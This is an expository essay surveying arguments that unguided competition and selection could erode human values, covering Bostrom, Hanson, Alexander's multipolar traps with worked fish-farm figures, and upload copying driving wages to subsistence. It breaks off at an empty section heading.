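# Unchecked human value evolution as a catastrophe in its own right

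## What does it mean to call unchecked human value evolution a catastrophe?

Value drift is change over time in what a population, a lineage or a single mind cares about. Most people regard it as an ordinary part of history. The medieval Church condemned lending at interest, churchgoers now take out mortgages, and hardly anyone considers the change a disaster. A small literature in philosophy, economics and the study of the long-term future is much more worried about one kind of drift. Some of its writers hold that unguided competition could slowly eliminate consciousness, leisure and care for others, and that this would be a loss on the scale of human extinction. It could happen without a war, a plague or a failure of artificial intelligence.

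The relevant kind of drift is selection, in which some types of agent, practice or value spread faster than others. It can happen without anyone changing their mind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) gives the example of the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control. Many members leave, but the sect has kept growing because the average Hutterite woman has nine children, according to figures published in 1985. Much of the literature also concerns uploads, which are human minds that run as software after a computer has scanned and reconstructed the brain. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, which would make selection much faster. Bostrom thinks that halting a harmful course of selection might require a singleton, a world order with only one independent decision-making power at the highest level, such as a world government.

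### Bostrom's "whimpers"

The worry predates the current debate over AI by decades. In *Evolved Preferences*, the economist Robin Hanson (1997) wrote that a rich and powerful civilisation of people like us might be glorious, since we would probably approve of its choices. He then asked whether evolutionary pressures would change the distribution of values among our descendants, and referred readers to economic research on how selection shapes preferences.

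Five years later, Bostrom (2002) included this worry in a general classification of disasters in *Existential Risks*. He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of the definition matters here because it includes disasters that people survive. He sorted the disasters into four groups. A bang is sudden extinction. In a crunch, people live on but never develop beyond what they are now. In a shriek, they do develop further, but the result covers only a sliver of what was possible and desirable, as when one self-enhancing upload takes over the world and arranges it to suit itself. In a whimper, a technologically transformed civilisation arises and then evolves, gradually and irrevocably, until the things we value have vanished or survive only to a minuscule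 degree.

Bostrom named two whimpers, conquest by aliens and the erosion of our potential "or even our core values" by evolution. He thought we could safely leave the aliens to later generations, but that the evolutionary whimper was already a serious concern for long-term strategy, because near-term choices might set humanity on a course that nobody could later change.

An appendix gives the reasoning in eleven steps, which Bostrom explicitly offered as a suggestive narrative, not a proof. It distinguishes two kinds of loss that matter for what counts as a catastrophe. Suppose some agents spend part of their resources on hobbies, meaning anything less than optimally productive, while their rivals do not. The hobbyists may lose only relatively, keeping what they have while their share of all resources shrinks, or they may lose absolutely and die out. If property rights held almost perfectly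 over cosmic distances, only the relative loss would follow. Bostrom still counted that as a whimper if the lost potential was great enough. So a world could qualify even if it had a few comfortable pockets of human life, if agents whose existence is worth nothing held nearly everything else. Readers who care mainly that people like us survive somewhere will not share this demanding standard.

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argued against what he called the Panglossian view, that we can trust evolution to keep improving things because it has produced minds, language and, lately, rising living standards. He argued that past progress may have been luck. Our existence is not evidence against this, because even if life died out early on 99.9 percent of the planets where it began, all observers would live on the planets where it survived. And even if progress was inevitable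 until now, it may still stop or reverse. Bostrom illustrated a reversal with two scenarios, one in which consciousness disappears and one in which conscious workers do nothing but drudgery, but he predicted neither. His stated aim was a more agnostic stance. The paper therefore supports calling unchecked evolution a serious risk, but not predicting that it will end in catastrophe.

### The parity argument

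Many people who fear AI would find it odd to fear their own great-grandchildren on the same grounds, but Hanson (2023), in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, thinks they have little reason to treat the cases so differently. He assumes that human culture is very plastic, that cultures have changed greatly over the past 100,000 years at rates that roughly track technological and economic change, and that those rates will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. He concludes that our descendants will probably soon have very different values, beliefs and behaviour, and so will be "unaligned" with us, a word people usually reserve for AI systems that do not do what we would have wanted. Hanson concedes that a single AI that suddenly improves itself and conquers the world would differ from such descendants in some ways. It would be metal and mathematics instead of flesh, it would change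 faster (implausibly fast, in his view), and it would be less likely to respect the property of obsolete humans. He doubts that the first difference can matter much.

A parity argument against fearing AI can then run as follows:

1. Human values have always drifted, often a long way, and will go on drifting.
2. AI successors with values unlike ours would only extend this process.
3. So if the value change that AI brings would be a catastrophe, human value drift is a catastrophe too.
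4. It is absurd to call human value drift a catastrophe.
5. So the value change that AI brings would not be a catastrophe.

Someone who regards unchecked human value evolution as a catastrophe can accept steps 1, 2 and 3 and reject only step 4. Step 5 then no longer follows. The remaining steps imply only that the two kinds of change are alike, so either both are catastrophic or neither is. Rejecting step 4 therefore removes a reason for comfort about AI, but doesn't by itself show that human value evolution is catastrophic.

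Hanson himself gives step 4 rather little support. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he grants that endless change might take civilisation where we do not want to be, and that we may just have been lucky so far. He says that central powers strong enough to control change worldwide "may be a proposal worth considering", and his complaint is that AI "isn't the fundamental problem". In defence of change, he argues that most people would have voted against most past changes had they understood what was coming, and notes that the public did in effect vote against nuclear energy once it could picture a nuclear future. If past change has been good on the whole, horror at a vivid description of the future is poor evidence that the future will be bad.

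The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) argues in *Does AI Risk "Other" the AIs?* that if Hanson is right, and human values would drift even without AI until our descendants built a world that was worthless from our point of view, then anyone who cares whether the future has value needs more control. The fact that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not make our values more Greek doesn't answer this argument, because almost any creature, even a suffering-maximiser, would be glad to have the values it has. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves would approve, on reflection, of how their successors turned out. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified they would be. He also admits that trying to control the values of future people still makes him uncomfortable, and he does not claim to have resolved this.

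### Value deathism

Hanson had taken a position on the moral question in 2010, in response to *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (2010), an essay by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Goertzel complained that the institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI, had never laid out a clear logical argument for its warnings. He doubted that human value was especially fragile, since it had always changed and would keep changing. In *Goertzel on Friendly AI* (2010), Hanson was more pessimistic about what would happen. He thought uncontrolled evolution in a competitive world would inevitably produce creatures with values different from ours, who would behave in ways we dislike. But he called this "ok (if not ideal)", and he judged an early attempt at world government to be the greater danger.

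Vladimir Nesov (2010), in *Value Deathism*, objected to both men. He uses "deathism" to describe how people who hate the prospect of dying, but believe they can hardly avoid it, persuade themselves that death is either an illusion, as with belief in an afterlife, or desirable. Nesov saw the same habit in the calm response to value drift. He argued that whether we can prevent a loss should not affect our judgment of whether it is a loss. He also argued that the speed of the change makes no difference. Gradual change passes for business as usual, but if the values that end up shaping the future are not ours, the future falls as far short of what it could have been as it would after a sudden break.

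The charge fits Hanson only loosely. "Not ideal" already concedes a loss, and his case against acting rests on the price of the cure.

One reader of the post compared preserving values to squaring the circle, and argued that people who learn something is impossible should stop trying to do it and even stop wanting it. This seems wrong, since a doctor can stop treating a dying patient without deciding that the death is fine. Another reader pointed out that "our values" might mean those of educated modern Westerners or a core common to all human civilisations so far. Losing the modern Western values could matter far less than losing the common core, and Goertzel and Hanson, who appealed to past changes, seemed to mean the Western ones. A further objection is harder to dismiss. The commenter already wanted future decision-makers to look at what the future is actually like and reflect on it before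 deciding, and for someone who wants this, some change in values is a success.

### Reflection, random drift and selection

That last objection requires distinguishing between causes of value change. Values can change through reflection, when people learn more or think harder and revise what they care about in a way they would have endorsed beforehand. A commenter on Nesov's post gave the example of lending at interest, which our ancestors disapproved of but would probably accept if they could see how well loans work in a modern economy. Carlsmith's example is Aristotle, who on a hopeful view of history would have given up his defence of slavery once somebody explained why it was wrong. Values can also drift at random, with no overall direction, as when an epidemic happens to kill one sect and spare its neighbour, or when children copy their parents imperfectly. The third cause is selection,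 which moves a population towards whatever values spread, whether or not anybody would approve of the result.

The objection is only to selection that nobody oversees. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* observes that a society may deliberately set up competition between firms for customers, or between politicians for votes, to serve a purpose. The objection also does not apply to values that change through reflection, so it does not require freezing present-day opinions. Random drift is an awkward middle case because it gives no assurance that good values will last but does not push steadily against them either. In practice these causes mix, and it can be hard to tell whether a creed won because it was persuasive on its merits or because its adherents had more children.

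Some arguments imply that random drift in values would be catastrophic too. The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky holds that human value is fragile, so that losing a single component could make the future worthless. Without boredom, for instance, our successors might replay one optimal experience forever. Carlsmith (2024), in *An Even Deeper Atheism*, considers how this reasoning applies to differences among humans. Some of his friends would be content to repeat the best experiences endlessly. If small differences in values ruin everything once a powerful agent pursues its goals hard enough, then most people are a threat by each other's standards, and nobody can trust even their own future self, whose values a good book or a love affair might have changed. This conclusion might be avoided if human values would converge on reflection, but Carlsmith calls that a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended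 empirical hypothesis". He does not hold the extreme view himself, though he thinks some familiar arguments about AI lean towards it.

The case against selection is stronger if it doesn't rely on fragility. If every small change counts as a catastrophe, step 4 of the parity argument starts to look right. The claim that selection could eliminate consciousness or kindness avoids that problem. The difficulty over convergence still partly applies, because people who reflect carefully may disagree about which losses are grave.

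### What the position has to establish

Without step 4, the position needs its own premises, two of which are mainly empirical. One is that when agents differ, pass on their traits and compete for limited resources, selection increases the population share of those that spread fastest. This is close to a truism, but whether future societies will meet those conditions is an open question.

Evolution can also spread traits that are not worth having. Bostrom gives the example of play, which presumably evolved in humans and other primates because it was adaptive. Nothing guarantees that the adaptive activities of the future will be ones we value, or that they will involve any consciousness. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson (2021) expects that with enough further evolution, our descendants are likely to know, directly and abstractly, that they simply value more descendants. He ranks this among the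 most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows, although he has long been used to the idea that distant descendants will be weird.

The claim that the loss could be vast and permanent is partly empirical and partly moral. Permanence is the empirical part, and Assadi describes two ways it could happen. Technological progress might stall, and the practices that are advantageous at that point could then stay dominant indefinitely. Or competition might change what the actors want, so that even if they later stop it and choose their future, they would choose based on wants that competition had already changed. The size of the loss is the moral part, because it depends on how much weight one gives to good lives that might have existed. Bostrom noticed that the assessment changes if "desirable" refers specially to people alive now, and he left that problem unresolved.

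The remaining premise is purely moral. Bostrom writes that whether a mind runs on neurons or on silicon seems "to make no fundamental moral difference". On this view, a future of curious, affectionate uploads who enjoyed their lives would not be a catastrophe, but a future of biological humans might be one if competition had left them interested only in reproduction.

An outcome is not necessarily a catastrophe just because nobody chose it. Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen, and adds that it "need not be a future that is unworthy of being chosen". A separate term, value erosion, from the political scientist Allan Dafoe, covers the case in which competitive pressure permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential. Assadi leaves to later work how good or bad an unchosen future would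 be, and argues only that value erosion may plausibly be an existential risk, and that efforts to reduce it may prove intractable or create serious risks of their own. Calling an unchosen future bad requires a separate argument about what it would lack. Someone who expects such a future to be populous and happy can accept Assadi's analysis of competition and still deny that anything has gone wrong.

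## How can competition destroy things that almost everyone wants to keep?

A society can end up in a condition that nearly all its members dislike without any of them being malicious or stupid. The best-known account of how this happens is *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Moloch is the ancient god to whom people supposedly sacrificed their children in exchange for victory in war, and Allen Ginsberg used him in a poem as an image of modern civilisation and its miseries. Alexander finds that imagining a demon running the world makes it easier to notice that nobody runs it.

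Scott Alexander builds on a passing remark of Bostrom's to imagine a country with two rules. Every citizen must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and all citizens must unite to kill anyone who breaks a rule, criticises one or fails to enforce one. Everyone hates the system, but anyone who expects the others to obey is safest obeying too. Nobody can safely stop first, so the system continues unless they all stop at once.

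Alexander's other cases mostly involve rivals in what he calls a multipolar trap, a competition in which each party gains by giving up something valued, and all end up worse off. Suppose people are competing for profit, votes or territory, and a chance arises to get more by sacrificing something else they care about. Those who make the sacrifice pull ahead, and the rest must copy them or drop out. Once everyone has made it, no one has an advantage, so the competitors are roughly where they started but without the thing they gave up. Then another such opportunity arises. Alexander expects this to continue until people have traded away everything they can.

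### The fish farms

His clearest example comes from *The Non-Libertarian FAQ*, which he wrote around 2012 and reposted on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in 2017 with a note that it no longer completely reflected his views. A thousand companies each own a fish farm on the same lake, and each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. But each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so when all thousand pollute, nobody earns anything. Then someone invents a filter that removes a farm's waste and costs $300 a month to run. All the farms install one, and each now earns $700 a month.

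A farmer called Steve then switches his filter off. If *k* farms run without filters, each of them earns 1,000 − *k* dollars a month, and each farm with a filter earns 700 − *k*.

| Farms without a filter | Monthly income without a filter | Monthly income with a filter | Income of all 1,000 farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $700 | $700,000 |
| 1 | $999 | $699 | $699,300 |
| 300 | $700 | $400 | $490,000 |
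| 400 | $600 | $300 | $420,000 |
| 999 | $1 | −$299 | $700 |
| 1,000 | $0 | – | $0 |

A farmer who switches off his filter gains $299 a month whatever the others do, because he saves $300 and loses $1 to his own waste. His waste also costs each of the other 999 farms $1, so the farms together lose $700. Once more than 300 farms have switched off their filters, even the polluters earn less than they did when everybody filtered. Farmers keep switching off anyway, because the next one to do so still gains $299. Once every filter is off, a farmer who turned his filter on again out of conscience would lose $299 a month.

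Steve sees the problem and proposes a pact to filter. Everyone signs except Mike, who earns $999 while the signatories earn $699, and the pact soon falls apart. A self-interested farmer has some reason to sign, but often more reason to stay out while the others sign. Dividing the lake into private plots wouldn't help, since waste drifts across boundaries. According to the FAQ, the most profitable solution is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten to use force against anybody who doesn't filter. On these figures, a reliable fine of $300 a month would be enough to keep everyone filtering.

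The fish farmers lose only money, but in another of Alexander's examples, rats lose their art. The rats arrive on an island full of food and spend their leisure making art. They multiply until there are ten thousand of them, the most the island can feed. This is a Malthusian condition, in which population grows until the average income is barely enough to live on. One sect then gives up art to spend more time looking for food, so slightly fewer of its members die in each generation. Eventually there are no artists left, and any sect that revives art dies out too.

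On the lake, the same thousand farmers change their behaviour in response to incentives, whereas art can disappear from the island without any rat changing its mind about it, because the artists leave fewer descendants. Only the second process is selection on values in the strict sense, a distinction the essay does not draw.

### What has held the traps back

Alexander asks why so much art, leisure and kindness survives if traps are so common. He offers four explanations but calls three of them bad reasons, meaning that he doesn't expect them to last.

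Spare resources can keep competition from destroying what people value. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the first animals to find it have more food than they need, until others arrive and the fast breeders multiply. Scott Alexander thinks we live in a similar period of plenty, which he calls an "age of whalefall" in "Meditations on Moloch". It has lasted partly because humans reproduce slowly. A pregnancy takes nine months, and a child needs care for eighteen years. A technology for making new agents quickly could use up the surplus unless everyone agreed not to use it.

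Physical limits also restrain competition. A slave owner who denied his slaves food and sleep would soon get less work out of them, so some cruelty is unprofitable. But owners could use drugs that keep slaves awake to work them harder, and satellite tracking could stop them from escaping. A robot that needs neither food nor sleep would remove the limit.

The third restraint is that many competitions reward giving people what they want. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia has to grow coffee that Americans will buy and offer conditions that Ethiopians will accept. This protects both groups only while the plantation needs them. It could start using a pesticide that makes customers ill without their knowing why. If a baby boom leaves five workers competing for each job, it can cut wages, and if someone invents a machine that picks coffee more cheaply, it can dismiss the workers. Alexander extends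 this to a point where machines do every job better than people. Businesses would then no longer need people as workers, or as customers, because people would have no income. Similarly, politicians need votes, but better propaganda could let them win votes without governing well.

Coordination is the one reason Alexander considers good. It requires an agreement and a way to enforce it, which can come from a government or from students who shun cheats. The internet may help by making it easier for people to find each other and organise. But the people who run institutions compete for jobs and status, and can fall into traps of their own. Coordination also works only while those who coordinate have more than half of the force, and a superintelligent machine would by definition have more force than everyone else combined. He therefore wants such a machine to share human values and rule on our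 behalf.

The case that the first three restraints will weaken is fairly strong, because each depends on a fact about human bodies or labour that technology could change. The fourth is harder to assess, because better technology creates new opportunities to sacrifice things for an advantage but may also make promises easier to monitor and enforce. Alexander does not estimate which effect will grow faster, so his argument does not fully support his statement that the limit of multipolar traps as technology approaches infinity is "very bad".

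### When the winners have no regrets

In a public talk in July 2025, Carlsmith called the essay a classic but said that it does not distinguish adequately between two problems. The first is negative-sum competition, where the outcome is worse for every participant than some alternative available to them. The second is competition that favours some values over others, which can happen even if nobody wastes anything.

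An arms race is a negative-sum competition. Two countries that fear each other build large arsenals, though both would rather keep small ones and spend the savings elsewhere. Alexander puts the defence spending of large countries at 5 to 30 percent of their budgets. An agreement may be very hard to reach, because each side has to trust the other's inspections and promises. But neither government likes the arms race for its own sake, so both would sign a treaty if they were confident it would hold. The fish farmers are in the same position, since each would rather accept enforcement and earn $700 than earn nothing.

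Carlsmith imagines a race to settle the universe. You want to use distant galaxies to build something good, and your rival wants to turn them into paperclips. Either of you might be able to travel slightly faster by burning up most of each galaxy on the way. You both want something left at the end, so you can both gain by agreeing not to burn them. This changes if your rival is a power-maximizer, an agent that values growth and resource use for their own sake, which Carlsmith also calls a "locust". It would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent sooner. An agreement to slow down offers it nothing, because it wants the waste that you want to avoid. You might still stop it by force, but you would be defeating an opponent rather than solving a problem you both have.

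Carlsmith presents this as a possibility and says he is no expert on the physics of space colonisation. Burning galaxies may bring no useful advantage, or a settled galaxy may be easy to defend. Whatever the physics, coordination can rescue people from an outcome they all regret, but not from one that the winners are content with.

The rats have both problems. By the end they are hungry and would all be better off under an enforceable limit on births, so part of their trouble is negative-sum. But no rat would support a treaty to bring back art, because the rats who cared about art have died out. While the artists were still a majority, they could have protected art by banning rats from abandoning it. Nearly all the rats valued art at the beginning, but that didn't protect it later, because competition changed which rats were left to decide.

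The fish farm example therefore supports only part of the essay's conclusion. It explains how people can fail to get what they all want, but not how they could stop wanting it. Alexander's most alarming predictions, in which art, love and finally consciousness disappear, need something closer to the island example. Carlsmith is optimistic that people can avoid many negative-sum outcomes by coordinating. He is less confident about the second problem, because he suspects that the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false. This assumption holds that agents with good values can copy any rival's strategy and so suffer no inherent disadvantage.

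### How common are the traps?

Competitors usually have some room to spare, which they can use for things that don't help them win. Some readers took the essay as proof that everything is bound to get worse, probably soon, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, thinks they have mistaken an extreme case for the normal one. They reason that competitors must make any sacrifice that makes them stronger, because somebody else will. This would be right under perfect competition, an economist's idealised market with many buyers and sellers, identical products, free entry, full information and no transport costs. Competition there pushes the price down to the cost of producing one more unit, so a firm that spends extra on treating its workers well has to charge more than its rivals and loses its customers.

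Mowshowitz answers each of the fourteen real-world traps that Alexander listed. He argues that poison does not keep ending up in coffee and that kingdoms do not reliably expand until they collapse. Most people caught in Malthusian traps still have lives outside work, and farming displaced most foragers but not all. Science has severe statistical problems, but scientists have worked together to expose them, and standards have improved. He jokingly concedes only the United States Congress, and adds that he has imagined much worse congresses.

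Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest. Mowshowitz argues that arms races seem to be under control because the United States has long complained that Europe and Japan spend too little on defence. But allies who save money by relying on American protection are free riding, which is also a coordination problem. Still, the list as a whole is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition quickly strips away whatever it can. It fits better with the essay itself, in which Alexander asks why things are not worse and offers his four restraints as the answer. Mowshowitz thinks those four restraints are an incomplete list. This could be an important objection if technology won't weaken the missing ones, but he doesn't name them there, and ends by asking what keeps producing such fortunate results.

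### Is a little unselfishness enough?

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a long reply on the blog Nintil, objects mainly to the essay's picture of people. It suggests that the problems look much less hopeless if we assume that people are 95 percent selfish instead of 100 percent. In the country of electric shocks, for instance, somebody would eventually tell their family over dinner that the rules are absurd. The family would all agree instead of killing them for it, then talk to their friends, and the system would gradually lose support.

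Nintil makes a similar point about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Real people, including prisoners, often cooperate in it. Most everyday dealings are also repeated, so a cheat has to worry about what the others will do next time.

The fish farms allow a rough test of these claims. Suppose that every farmer will switch off his filter for good as soon as anyone else does. A cheat earns an extra $299 in the first month but loses $700 in every month after that. Even a farmer who valued a dollar next month at only 30 cents today would do better to keep filtering. Repetition can therefore protect the lake in principle, but in practice a thousand farmers would have to notice a single cheat and then ruin themselves to punish him, and one broken filter could end the cooperation.

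Unselfishness alone works less well. Suppose a farmer values each dollar his neighbours lose at 5 cents of his own money. He then counts the harm from his pollution as about $50, which is less than the $299 he gains by polluting. He would have to value their dollars at about 30 cents to keep his filter running, although 5 cents would be enough if the filter cost $40. Whether a little concern for others is enough therefore depends on how much it costs to act on it. If instead 5 percent of the farmers always filter and the rest are entirely selfish, the 950 polluters earn $50 a month each, while the 50 who filter lose $250 a month each and presumably go out of business.

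A small amount of goodwill is better used to fix the system. Nintil argues that people can have an incentive to fix a bad system simply because they want it fixed. A farmer who won't give up $299 every month may be willing to spend a few evenings setting up an inspectorate, and after that nobody has to be generous. The evidence on regulation gives this some support. Nintil cites research that finds no race to the bottom in emissions or environmental certification, whereas environmental rules should be collapsing if jurisdictions had to undercut each other to attract business. There is some evidence of such a race in the labour rules of some countries. Nintil also admits that education, where students compete for prestigious degrees partly to impress employers, is one of the best examples of a trap.

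Alexander, relying on the historian John Moes, described the brutal slavery of the American South as economically inefficient, which suggested that competition limits cruelty. Nintil replies that the scholarly consensus, following the economic historian Robert Fogel, is that it was efficient. If so, that limit was weaker than Alexander thought. Nintil adds that people can give up slavery because they believe it is wrong, even where it is profitable, in which case abolition depends entirely on moral conviction and the power to act on it.

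### Alexander's answer, and the long run

The FAQ had already considered the objection that the fish farmers would voluntarily keep a pact that benefits them all. "Empirically, no," Alexander answers, and cites the northern cod fishery off Canada. Environmentalists warn that a fishery is about to collapse, and the fishermen are worried too, but none of them wants to catch less, because competitors would take the difference. So the fish run out and everybody goes out of business. He grants that some ingenious scheme of private ownership might have saved the cod, but says the fishermen never adopted or even recommended one.

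He is equally doubtful that customers can solve such problems by shopping elsewhere. Nintil proposes that people who want to protect Ethiopian jobs from coffee-picking robots could buy "Fair Employment" coffee, picked by hand. In the FAQ's example, a company with a million customers, each paying $100 a year, earns an extra $10 million by doing something dreadful. A customer who leaves costs the company $100 and has to pay a rival $50 more for the same goods. A boycott outweighs the company's gain only if more than 100,000 people join, and anyone who expects that many others to join can save $50 by not joining.

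These answers count against the view that goodwill is usually enough, but not against the view that societies can escape traps. Alexander doesn't intend them to challenge the second view, since he says that fisheries with government quotas have done much better. The cod are also a case of negative-sum competition, because the fishermen themselves wanted there to be fish.

Neither critic offers much reassurance about the distant future. Mowshowitz says the resistance he describes "won't cut it" against an artificial general intelligence or any other very strong optimisation process. A process that optimises hard enough for one goal takes resources from everything outside that goal. He criticises people who talk as if this had already happened.

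Nintil's reply points out that firms and governments can look ahead, whereas evolution would do nothing about an approaching asteroid. It also suggests that if the rats divided the island into private plots, some could limit their families and live well while the rest remained crowded, as long as they all respected each other's rights. Alexander doubts that such a refuge would last, because a society that walls itself off still faces foreign armies, goods, ideas and diseases. He argues that it must compete, spend more and more on keeping them out, or collapse.

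Nintil also takes comfort from birth rates, which have fallen below two children per woman in rich countries. A low average can hide a minority that has many children, but that isn't enough to make the minority grow if too many of the children leave. Alexander discusses the Quiverfull movement, Christians who believe God wants them to have as many children as possible. They calculate that if they start as 2 percent of the population and have eight children per couple while everyone else has two, they will be half the population within three generations. By their own account, though, 80 percent of very religious children leave the church as adults. At that rate only 1.6 of the eight would stay, fewer than the two needed to replace their parents. Persuasion can evidently outweigh high birth rates, but this is good news only if the persuasive ideas are good, and Alexander notes that ideas can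 also spread because they are catchy rather than true.

Most of these objections are about whether people with fixed preferences would find a way out. That fits the lake, where the farmers want clean water throughout, but it leaves open what happens when competition changes the preferences themselves. A modest concern for others may hold a pact together while nearly everyone has it, but if agents without that concern multiply faster, the pact loses both its supporters and its enforcers. They may not multiply faster, since agents who can trust each other sometimes win because of that trust.

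## Why would selection act faster on uploads than on people?

Selection can change a population's values only as fast as its members reproduce and pass those values on. Humans reproduce slowly, and their children often reject the values they were taught. Uploads could copy themselves quickly and almost perfectly, which is why Bostrom and Hanson think selection on values could again become powerful.

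### Why Malthus has been wrong so far

The economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that the poor could never escape poverty for good. If their condition improved, more of their children would survive, and the larger population would use up the gain. Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population, and for about two centuries it has. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom used figures from the early 2000s to put population growth at just over 1 percent a year and economic growth at about 3 percent. At those rates, income per person doubles about every 35 years.

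Bostrom attributes this good fortune partly to two things that slow population growth. The first is that people don't try very hard to reproduce. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would probably do best to donate to sperm banks, but few men feel any urge to. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium, because our desires evolved in an environment that no longer exists and don't maximise our number of descendants in the present one. The second, which Alexander also noted, is that pregnancy and childhood take a long time.

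The first brake matters more than one might expect. If every woman had nine children, like the Hutterites, and every child survived and did the same, the population would grow 4.5-fold each generation. At 25 years per generation, that is about 6 percent a year, twice the rate of economic growth in Bostrom's figures. Incomes have kept rising largely because people want much smaller families than they could have.

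Bostrom thinks that if technology and society stayed frozen in their present state, people would evolve either a direct desire for descendants or a strong dislike of birth control, and Malthus would eventually be right. Cultural evolution might produce the same result sooner. But Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, noted that a few centuries of rising wealth amount to only about a dozen generations, and that the world seemed to be changing too fast for Darwinian evolution to catch up. If economic growth kept accelerating, the economy would soon grow faster than ordinary humans can have babies. Incomes would then have to rise until somebody invented artificial wombs, or until raw materials or new ideas began to run out.

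### What copying changes

An upload deciding whether to copy itself is much like a parent deciding whether to have a child, except that the copy needs no pregnancy, childhood or schooling. It starts as an adult with all of the original's skills and can work at once. Bostrom thinks a population of uploads could double in days or less. Hanson expects it to grow as fast as factories can build the computers it runs on, provided someone pays for them.

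Copying would immediately remove the biological limit on how fast people can reproduce, but uploads would still have to want copies of themselves. Most might be horrified by the idea of a thousand duplicates. Selection would favor the few who like the idea, because their copies would like it too, and they would soon outnumber the rest. Human parents pass on their values much less reliably. Most of the Quiverfull parents' children, for example, left the church. Hanson thinks that accurate copying would leave less room for outside ideas to interfere.

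A copy's values could still change as it had new experiences. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes how a lineage could prevent this. Each copy would work for a limited time and then consent to deletion, and a fresh copy of the same saved mind would replace it. Few people would agree to this now, but a lineage that did could keep the same values indefinitely.

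Investors could speed up selection further. Hanson expects lenders to look for capable people with unusually extreme and pliable values, since those people would be most likely to repay the cost of copying them. He says someone might also try to change an upload's values with the equivalent of drugs or even torture, restarting from the same saved mind after each attempt. He does not recommend this, and suspects human values vary enough to make it unnecessary.

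### The contract lawyer's wage

Hanson's argument about wages begins with an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, spouse and possessions, and the copy would start with nothing. She might agree if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether the copy could earn enough.

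Suppose a lawyer earns $100,000 a year, an upload costs $10,000 a year to run, and one upload lawyer considers life worth living on $12,000 a year. A copy of her could afford large loan repayments, so a lender would pay for the computer. The same is true of each further copy. Pay falls as lawyers become more plentiful, but she has reason to keep copying herself until it reaches $12,000. If another upload lawyer would accept $11,000, pay falls to $11,000 instead.

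The argument holds even if only a few uploads think this way, as long as there are too many of them to conspire to keep wages high. The number of lawyers rises, but those who insist on better pay lose their work, and a large fraction of those employed may be copies of one person. Trades that no upload has learned yet are not safe either, because investors would pay to train copies for any trade where wages were high enough to cover the cost.

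Hanson describes two limits that could stop upload wages from falling further. The first is the wage at which almost no capable upload thinks another copy is worth making. The second is subsistence, where a further cut would reduce an upload's productivity so much that it could not pay even for the lower standard of living. If values stayed fixed, the first limit would apply well before the second, because few people today would agree to live at subsistence. But the uploads who accept the lowest wages make the most copies, so selection keeps lowering the first limit.

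In an interview for Gizmodo's *What Will Life Be Like When Digital Brains Outnumber Humans*, Hanson divided an upload's eventual wage into three parts: the cost of the hardware, each copy's share of the cost of training, and the extra pay needed to attract a second productive upload to compete for the work. If a million copies share a million dollars of training, it adds only a dollar to each copy's wage. Shulman reaches a similar result from the price of hardware. If renting a computer costs less than an upload can earn, people will make more copies, which raises rents and lowers wages until the two are equal.

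How close wages would come to subsistence is uncertain. Hanson developed the scenario in his book *The Age of Em*, which calls an upload an "em". In a 2016 review, also titled *The Age of Em*, Bayesian Investor notes that ems have some ability to restrain wage competition, though less than they want. The reviewer thinks it matters whether wages are 50 percent above subsistence or 1 percent, and that Hanson hints at 50. The larger margin would leave uploads more to spend on things other than survival.

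Wages can also fall while total wealth grows rapidly. In Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, human wages first rise as computers make workers more productive, and may later fall as fast as computer prices once machines can replace them. The economist Bryan Caplan, a friendly critic, accepts the basic point. In *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (Bet On It), he writes that the Malthusian model has been "a colossal failure" for biological humans but finally applies once people can copy minds like software.

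Hanson's 1994 scenario assumes that uploads arrive before human-level AI, because he thought designing a mind might be harder than copying one. That order looks less likely now. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) applies similar reasoning to any digital mind that software can reproduce, so wages would fall whichever comes first. But the order would still matter for human values, because selection among uploads matters only if employers still have a use for them.

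### Why growth would not keep up

Hanson's baseline is an upload economy that doubles at least every month, according to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*. Suppose output doubles every month but copies double every day. After 30 days there are 2^30 copies for every original but only twice as much output, so output per head has fallen by a factor of 2^29, or about 537 million.

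No population could get that far. Even if uploads began with incomes 1,000 times what they needed to survive, they would reach subsistence in just over ten days. After that, they could multiply only as fast as the economy could supply computers and power, so in this example their numbers could only double each month. The calculation also unrealistically assumes that the extra workers would not make output grow any faster. It shows only that income per head collapses whenever copies multiply much faster than output, unless subsistence or regulation stops them.

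Colonising space would not solve the problem. Bostrom points out that even if we expanded in every direction at the speed of light, our resources would grow only polynomially, while a population can grow exponentially. A sphere expanding at a constant speed has eight times as much volume after 200 years as after 100. A population that doubled every year would grow by a factor of about a million trillion trillion (2^100) over the same century.

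Welfare payments would not solve the problem either. Bostrom argues that a programme that guaranteed every upload a minimum income but allowed unlimited copying would quickly go bankrupt, however fast the economy grew. Shulman and Bostrom consider a universal basic income that includes digital minds. Digital minds could live on much less than a human body needs, so more of them might keep claiming an equal payment even after it had fallen too low to feed a human.

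### How fast the slower type loses ground

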